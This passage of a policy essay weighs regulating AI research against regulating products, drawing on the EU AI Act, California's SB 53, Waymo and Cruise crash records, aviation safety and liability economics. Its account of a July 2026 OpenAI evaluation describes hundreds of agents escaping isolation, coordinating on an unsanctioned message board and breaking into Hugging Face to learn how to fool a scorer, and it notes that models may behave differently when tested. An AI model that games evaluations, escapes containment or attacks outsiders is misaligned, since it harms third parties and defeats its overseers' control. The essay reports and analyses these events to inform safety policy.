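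The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider has to test such a model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so European law currently places more obligations on the companies that make these models than on those that use AI for hiring or lending.

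The Act still leaves a gap for models that companies use only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its most capable system for its own researchers could therefore avoid many of the duties it would have if it released a weaker one.

California went further in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to send summaries to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or to follow its own safety framework, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). In the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act aimed partly at models that escape their developers' control. Lieu cited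 OpenAI's July 2026 accident, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #179 Part 2*.

### Harm that begins in the laboratory

In the summer of 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. The disease no longer occurred naturally, but a laboratory on the floor below her workplace was studying the virus. Parker died in September, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught the disease and survived, and the head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory and suspected that it had travelled through an air duct. A court later acquitted the university of safety offences, and nobody has proved how the virus reached Parker.

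No rule about products or uses could have protected Parker, because there was no product and the virus was being used only for research. Ng accepts this reasoning for biology. In the 2023 conversation with LeCun, he approved of the containment rules that biologists set for recombinant DNA work in 1975, because a pathogen might escape and infect people. He thought AI was a bad comparison because he saw no realistic risk that an AI would escape. He had in mind a system that could outwit billions of people, which he judged implausible for decades at least.

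Three years later some AI agents did escape, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models included an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of one of the models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Hundreds of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

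Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI confirmed that figure and called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

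The agents were trying to pass the test. Some had impossible tasks, and they soon found a way to generate the required answers without solving the tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject these answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, the check they were trying to evade did not exist.

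METR's inquiry concentrated on one week and missed a small part of the activity. To read more than a thousand long transcripts, METR relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said the cuts took out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it pointed out.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know for about a week what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led investigators to OpenAI's own agents, and the company took responsibility on July 21. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.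 The models also lacked "the same type of safeguards" that OpenAI puts on its public products, because this was an internal evaluation.

The models were under test and had no outside users when they attacked another company, so by Ng's definition they were still technology. Article 2(8) of the AI Act would also appear to exempt the evaluation. The article's exception for real-world testing was presumably written for planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned to test its models on Hugging Face. Laws against hacking and rules on liability still apply, and in November California sued OpenAI over the incident. Etzioni's rule that the builder answers for the harm works as well for a model under test as for a product. But such laws mostly operate after the damage is done.

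The incident also weakens part of Ng's case against worrying about extreme risks. To show how people might estimate the chance of human extinction from AI within a century, his Senate statement multiplies three probabilities:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million.

The 0.001 is Ng's upper estimate of the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He chose such a low number partly because advanced systems already know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Their behaviour shows that a system can know what its developers want and do something else, although breaking into a company to cheat on a test is very far from extinction, and Ng offered his figures only as an illustration.

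### A failure of containment

Defenders of the caution argument can reply that both accidents happened because researchers failed to contain something dangerous, and that they needed better barriers and alarms. The evidence for this is good. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and it has since tightened its monitoring and its isolation of models under test. Its technical report lists, among its lessons, that security controls should be robust and independent of one another. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attack would have succeeded whatever OpenAI did.

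LeCun could add that this is how he expected safety to improve. A real harm occurred on a fairly small scale, and the developer corrected the fault. But OpenAI had not chosen to keep the harm small. It thought it was running a closed test, and it noticed the breach only after the attack was over. The same agents might have found a reason to break into a hospital.

Anyone who proposes containment in reply concedes that research can injure outsiders before anything is released, so rules that apply only once a product reaches the market come too late. This means giving up the policy of regulating only uses, but not the broader argument for caution, since containment is a form of care. Ng could accept this change quite easily. He already accepts containment for pathogens, and after July 2026 he would only have to put some AI experiments in the same category.

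The reply is harder to reconcile with the claim that care needs no extra time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company temporarily slowed the scaling of its models so that it could bring its monitoring, alignment and security up to the necessary standard. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI judged that it could not take enough care at full speed, although the pause was short and a different developer might have managed without one.

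Another reply is that rules on testing do not slow research. A law can require isolated computers, continuous monitoring and outside inspectors while capability research goes on at the same speed. Hospitals and chemical plants work under safety rules, and nobody calls this a moratorium. This is a fair point, and it shows that regulators can do something other than ignore a laboratory or close it. But people who make this reply have accepted that the state may regulate research as well as products, so the remaining dispute is about how strict the rules should be.

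Such rules slow research only if other work has to wait for the checks they require. Two weeks of safety checks that run alongside the rest of a project don't delay new capabilities, but if each of six successive stages must wait two weeks for its checks, the capabilities arrive about three months late. Curl and Rozenshtein list slower innovation among the drawbacks of extensive testing requirements, along with an advantage for large companies that can afford to comply.

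After Parker's death, the World Health Organization persuaded laboratories to destroy their smallpox virus or hand it over, until only one laboratory in the United States and one in the Soviet Union officially held any. This was a safety measure, but it also ended work with live smallpox virus almost everywhere else. Scientists and governments have placed moratoria on other biological research, and these were more openly meant to stop the research.

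### Releases that nobody can undo

Correcting a product as its faults appear, as LeCun recommends, works well when the manufacturer can reach the copies already in use. Imagine a fault that does one unit of harm a month in a product that people keep for 36 months. The maker discovers the fault after three months and recalls the product, and owners bring in nine copies out of ten for repair. Total harm is then

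3 + (0.1 × 33) = 6.3 units,

instead of 36. The recall has prevented more than four-fifths of the harm, and the maker did not have to foresee the fault.

The second term barely shrinks when a model's weights are open. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot take back the old one, and the people who most want the dangerous version have the least reason to update. The developer therefore has to find faults before release, during the research and testing that this policy would leave unregulated.

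Before publishing a model's weights, a company can offer the model through its own computers for months, watch how people misuse it, and withdraw it if necessary. But publishing the weights would still be a single decision with permanent effects, so the product-by-product approach needs an exception for it, or at least a stricter test.

Stolen weights are a harder case because a thief can take them before the model is released. A developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it from customers has done what advocates of caution recommend. It also has a file that criminals and foreign governments want, and rules about products don't protect that file. Good security helps a great deal, but the danger begins as soon as the model exists, and a company that trained it a year later would have to guard it for one year less.

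Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could contain dangerous models for long. They argue in the 2026 essay that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because bomb-makers needed enriched uranium. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford made a related point on stage with Ng and Hinton, noting that physicists publish freely while governments control uranium tightly. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no equally good physical bottleneck. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restricting releases would delay the spread of capabilities by a few months and require ever stricter controls on what people may publish. A cheaper way to train models could then undo the effort. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise thinks that a serious attempt to lock down model weights would be ineffective and would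 damage freedom.

All three prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures help regardless of who built the model or how an attacker obtained it, and they would also help against attackers who used no AI.

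Resilience is a good answer to the irreversibility of release, but it takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and they concede that testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare. Bostrom's case for short delays applies here, since a hospital could use even a few months to repair its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gain is too small to justify intrusive controls. Whether they are right depends on how burdensome the controls would be and what defenders would do with the time.

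### Too many uses to list

Ng observes that it is almost hard to say what electricity is good for, because people use it for so many things. He takes this as a reason to regulate each application separately, but it also makes the list of applications very difficult to complete. An agency can test a diagnostic program on patients' records because it knows what the program is for. A general-purpose model may draft a contract and then search for flaws in software, and the person using it may not have planned the second task.

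The phishing defences that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss are a partial solution, because they protect the target without requiring anyone to predict how an attacker will use AI. This works best when the target knows what kind of attack to expect and has the resources to defend against it. Banks usually do, but a village school may not have anyone to install the updates.

Regulating the developer avoids the need for the list. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a security flaw in a base model can pass to every application built on it, so one test of the model may replace hundreds of tests of those applications. But rules for developers are imprecise, because nobody can say exactly how safe is "safe enough" for a tool with countless uses. Developers may also tune their models to pass the required tests, and it may be unfair to blame them when someone else uses an open model in a way they never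 imagined.

Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a principle from the economics of law that assigns responsibility to whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. This principle does not generally favor regulating uses over regulating research. An employer is probably best placed to notice that its hiring software rejects qualified women. But a model's developer can more cheaply fix a flaw that appears in a thousand products, and only the developer can keep a model from escaping during testing.

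The principle also helps answer Ng's objection about horsepower. He is right that computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a small model can give deadly medical advice. But the AI Act's threshold mainly determines who must run tests and report the results, and does not forbid training a larger model. Regulators use similarly crude measures elsewhere. European licensing rules, for example, limit new motorcyclists to less powerful machines.

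AI research is now one of AI's uses. When OpenAI's agents write code for the company's next model, they do a particular job for particular people, which is roughly what Ng means by an application, but they are also part of the research he wants regulators to leave alone. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a laboratory may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Such a rule would regulate a use of AI, but it would also slow research, because developers would have to start on each new model with help from an older one.

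## What careful development and release have achieved

A good test of premise 2, that harm depends on people's choices, would compare two developers that drew on much the same research but took different amounts of care. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, are close to such a pair. Both ran robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023. Waymo has since expanded to several more cities. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along the street.

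### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. At the rates Waymo gives, its cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers.

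The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, those involving pedestrians by 93 percent and those involving cyclists by 86 percent. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent, probably because careful driving can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, but it doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries. Peer-reviewed papers describe the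 method, though Waymo's own staff wrote them.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

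This method relies on the researchers' judgement rather than on an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report, so it is reassuring that its results also favour Waymo. The mileage figures still come from the company. Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

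Waymo's advantage in injuries is partly due to the fact that nearly half of its cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which left fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A car that beats it is safer than the driving it replaces, but may still be less safe than a sober, attentive person. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

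Waymo has also had trouble correcting a known fault. Its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. The company said it had updated every affected car in November 2025, and then recalled the software in December. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the November update and that NHTSA is reviewing whether the remedy was adequate.

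### Waymo and Cruise in the same city

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies directly, using state and federal records of non-freeway driving in San Francisco.

| Type of driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers, 2020 | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Self-driving cars with a safety driver, 2020–22 | 9,206,603 | 145 | 15.7 |
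| Waymo, driverless, 2022–23 | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, no fares, 2022–23 | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paying passengers, 2022–23 | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's. Chen and Shladover call their analysis tentative because the driverless samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If both companies had crashed at the same rate, Waymo would have had about 33 of their 58 crashes, but it had 14. Differences in the streets and hours they drove may explain part of the gap.

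It is less clear whether Cruise was worse than human drivers. Cruise had announced that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million miles. Its benchmark was one human crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, which is more than four times the rate in Uber's records. Chen and Shladover suspect that the benchmark counted some crashes twice. Uber's figure, however, may be too low because drivers don't tell Uber about every scrape. The comparison between Cruise and Waymo avoids this problem, since both had to report even minor contact.

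In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues judged about 35 percent of Cruise's crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. This suggests that Cruise was not simply reporting more minor crashes. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data.

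### The collision of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car could not avoid running over her, and it stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. According to Cruise's published engineering analysis, an error in the car's map contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

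More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials the next day. Cruise planned to play a video of the whole accident without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, according to Luu's summary of the inquiry. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

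Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. That is hard to reconcile with what Cruise admitted a year later. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a written report to NHTSA that left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the accident that did not correct the omission. Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics.

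General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). KQED notes that the unit was also losing money, so the collision was probably not the only reason for the decision.

The fault is good evidence for premise 2. Cruise changed the software and filed a recall in November 2023, within weeks of the collision and without needing a scientific discovery. The same sensors and much the same program could have kept the car still, and the woman would probably have been hurt less. The false report was also a choice, and it deprived regulators of information they needed to protect other people.

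### Waymo's other advantages

Waymo differed from Cruise in more than its caution. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. According to the figures that Teoh and colleagues use, its cars drove 0.3 million driverless miles in 2021, 0.5 million in 2022, 9.1 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. A fault in a small fleet hurts few people before engineers find it, so Waymo's slow start may have prevented harm even where its engineering was no better.

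This slowness was a form of caution, since Waymo held its product back while it continued its research. But fewer miles also meant less data, so limiting deployment probably slowed Waymo's technical progress. This counts against the claim that caution causes no delay. Waymo's record also counts against the idea that a careful developer must stay slow, because between 2023 and 2024 its mileage more than quadrupled while its rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

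Regulators imposed some of the caution. California issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service. Cruise held the same kinds of permits as Waymo, so the rules don't explain the difference between the two companies, though both might have been more reckless without the rules. Two companies are a very small sample. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board, and Uber later gave up its programme too.

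### Commercial aviation

Airlines provide a much longer record. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a scheduled flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or attack. That risk fell roughly fortyfold while the number of passengers grew enormously. It was about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77, 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–97, 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–17 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

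Manufacturers deserve part of the credit, but their care often depended on what accident investigators had discovered. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as flights would, until the metal cracked near a corner of an opening in the cabin. De Havilland was careful by the standards of the time and had run its own fatigue tests, but it had used a section that had already undergone much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal and made the cabin look safer than it was. Its competitors then used the investigators' findings to build better aircraft.

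Regulators matter most when a remedy is known but not everyone has adopted it. By the early 1970s the engineer Don Bateman had developed a device that warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground. Some airlines installed it voluntarily. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration soon required the device on large American airliners.

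Barnett and Reig Torra also found that in 2018–22 the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was more than thirty times the risk in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so training, maintenance, air traffic control and government inspection must account for much of the difference, although airlines in poorer countries also tend to fly older planes.

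Both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing gave the plane software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and did not describe the software in the pilots' manuals. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. One plane crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the model. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors. This fix used existing technology, as Cruise's did, and Boeing, like Cruise, later admitted that employees had misled its regulator.

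Nobody can divide the credit for aviation's safety record exactly among makers, airlines, regulators and investigators, but the record shows that makers' care works much better when outsiders can inspect it and publish what went wrong. Dario Amodei asked AI companies for something similar at the September 2026 conference. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he compared their situation with the car industry's and said that after one company has an accident, the others should examine their own operations rather than attack that company.

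Aviation also had the advantage of a stable design. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958, so engineers have spent more than six decades perfecting one general kind of machine, whereas AI developers replace their best models every few months.

### Release choices in AI

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

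On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction had given defenders about two months before the public could use that class of model, and the safeguards were meant to prevent the most dangerous uses afterwards. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Anthropic could have extended the restriction by several months before other developers were likely to catch up.

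The known benefit is modest. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Each fix removes a flaw that attackers could exploit, whatever tools they use. But only about 4 percent of the flaws were fixed, and nobody knows how many of those an attacker would have found. The restriction may have prevented serious attacks in the spring of 2026, but it is also possible that none would have happened without it.

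There is even less evidence about what Meta gained by delaying its Muse agent, a delay that Mark Zuckerberg cited as an example of a company acting without a coordinated slowdown. Meta had good reason to look for security flaws before releasing an agent that can buy things. But in the remarks Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, Zuckerberg did not name a flaw that Meta found or a harm that the delay prevented.

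The effect of care is easier to estimate for robotaxis, because their injury rate per mile can be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. There is no such figure for Muse or Mythos Preview, and no less careful company released a similar model at the same time. Both decisions look sensible, but they are weak evidence about how much care reduces harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

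### Whether the record carries over

Amodei thinks careful developers can make AI's risks very small. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but writes that "in my view our track record validates the overall strategy". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. According to this theory, the risks will fall to an acceptable level if AI developers do their jobs very well and add moderate caution.

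Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by doing their work badly, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But Anthropic is working towards superintelligence, and for that he considers even the best practices it hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate".

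Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts the theory rather than arguing for it. This is a little unfair, since Amodei does name the choices he thinks matter. But Amodei lacks evidence that these choices would be enough for a system much more capable than any that exists. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has to believe the theory because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

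Both sides can cite robotaxis as evidence. Waymo's safety record held up as the service grew much larger and entered new cities, which suggests that good practices can carry over to harder conditions. But Teoh and colleagues do not assume that their results apply to places where Waymo has yet to drive. Going from today's models to superintelligence would also be a much larger change than Waymo's expansion from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

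The worst outcomes are also the hardest to learn about from experience. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash for about every 45 million miles. By a standard statistical rule, a fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive roughly three times as far,

3 × 45 million = 135 million miles,

before anyone could say with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. The Waymo cars in the study had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, which human drivers would also manage about one time in three. Car makers can collect this evidence because a fatal crash, however terrible, leaves the rest of the fleet and the city intact. A developer of superintelligence could not establish the rate of catastrophes in the same way.

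Defenders of operational excellence can argue that minor failures give warning of major ones. Aviation investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and AI developers can study small acts of disobedience in weaker models. This is reasonable if more capable systems fail in the same ways as their predecessors and people have enough time to study each generation. But new designs can fail in ways their makers' tests did not reveal, as the de Havilland Comet did. Some AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which an aircraft could not do.

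Mowshowitz's other objection is that Anthropic's attempt to lead in capability encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence. Anthropic tries to lead partly so that competitors will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", but Mowshowitz points out that a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, a developer could make each of its models safer and still increase the total risk by speeding up the development of everyone's next models.

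## Whether developers have reason to be cautious enough

Waymo's record suggests that a careful developer can prevent a lot of harm, at least with cars. But premise 3 also requires developers to be willing to take that care. People who oppose slowing AI research often argue that companies already have good reason to be careful, because unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits.

### Customers and market forces

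In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argued that laboratories have a strong incentive to improve alignment because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", in a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. He also said that AI companies face "significant liability" and that every laboratory can choose a safe pace for itself, ABC News reported. On the same day, Jensen Huang told a conference that companies should pause if they notice that their own products are unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". "The market forces are already there," he said, and he saw no need for new laws, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

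Both men have a financial interest in the matter. Meta had just launched its Muse agent, and Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its orders. Their argument could still be correct.

Commercial pressure gives developers enough reason to prevent many everyday faults. If a shopping agent keeps ordering the wrong shoes, its owner will complain and switch to another company's agent. But Zuckerberg is talking about agents that are misaligned with their users, and an agent can do exactly what its user wants while hurting someone else, for example by writing convincing lies for a swindler. Customers also can't respond to faults they don't notice, such as a security hole that an agent leaves in a program that otherwise works well. And models still being tested have no customers to complain or leave, as was the case with the OpenAI agents that attacked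 Hugging Face in July.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta was committing most of its computing power to serving people rather than to a race for self-improving AI. This commitment doesn't necessarily limit capability research, because it concerns a share of computing power rather than an amount. For example, a company that cuts research from 50 to 30 percent of its computing power while doubling the total uses 20 percent more computing power for research than before.

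### The race to the top

Dario Amodei also relies on competition, but he expects it to work through recruits as much as through customers. He writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it.

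AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so recruits' preferences could plausibly spread safety practices from one company to another. Some practices have spread. Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within about eight months. In September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Huamani. But governments were also pressing for safety policies by 2024, so recruits' preferences can't fully explain the spread.

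Amodei's evidence is his own account of hiring at his company, Anthropic. Some candidates who chose Anthropic for the salary may have cited its principles instead. Recruits can also reward a company only for the precautions they can see. Applicants can read a published policy, but few will know whether anyone checks the alerts from a company's monitoring system.

A rival can copy an easy practice to win back recruits, but it has much less reason to copy one that would lose it the lead. Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. He doesn't estimate whether the race to the bottom is stronger than the race to copy cautious practices.

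### Liability and its limits

Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. A factory that pays nothing for polluting a river will usually pollute too much, and an AI company that pays nothing for harm to outsiders will spend too little on preventing it. Courts can correct this by making the company pay for the damage, but they can't collect more than the company has.

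Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows from this limit. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the loss and y the firm's assets. Society is best off if the firm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)L.

A firm that is liable for every accident, and cares only about its average outcome, instead minimises

x + p(x)y,

because it can't lose more than it owns. If y is smaller than L, the firm takes too little care, and if y is small enough it takes none. It may also take up activities that it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of a utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

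Suppose an AI company with assets of $100 billion could cause an accident costing $2 trillion, and a safeguard would cut the chance of it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society (0.5 percent of $2 trillion) but only $0.5 billion to the company (0.5 percent of the $100 billion it could lose). If the safeguard costs $2 billion, the company has no financial reason to buy it.

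These figures are invented, but they show where Zuckerberg's point about liability holds. Meta could pay for almost any ordinary accident, so liability gives it a proper incentive to prevent a data breach or a faulty shopping agent. But nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone, and no company could pay for a pandemic like Covid-19. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that it would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

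A firm's caution also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the safeguard in the example costs $0.8 billion. Under strict liability the company refuses it, because it saves only $0.5 billion in expected damages. Under negligence the company buys it, because doing so removes its whole expected bill of $1 billion. Shavell shows in general that this effect makes the problem less severe under negligence.

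For negligence to work, though, a court has to know which safeguards a careful company would have used. A company that has used them pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell points out that firms under this rule will engage in dangerous activities too often, even if they are rich enough to pay for all the harm. In the case of AI, a negligence rule could give a company reason to install safeguards on its next model, but would give it little reason to consider waiting a year to build it.

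Insurance could make up for a firm's lack of assets, but the firms that need it most have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 in assets insures against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that person would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that the law has to require insurance, and that insurers can then charge riskier firms more. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms with few assets take too little care, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

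Shavell adds that insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe it. An insurer can easily check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may not know how well the plant trains its operators. Much of AI safety is like operator training in this respect. Shavell (2005) examines an alternative, which is to let firms undertake a dangerous activity only if they have a minimum amount of assets. In AI, this would favour the largest companies.

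Nuclear power provides a precedent for combining liability with compulsory insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making the developers of frontier models strictly liable for certain serious accidents, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the cap is well above what the company could pay by itself, compulsory insurance therefore increases the share of the harm that it has to take into account, even though its liability is capped.

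The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages for the risk of a disaster too large to insure when a smaller accident shows that a company took that risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that no court has used punitive damages this way and that doing so may be unconstitutional. It suggests that governments act as insurers of last resort, but acknowledges that they couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

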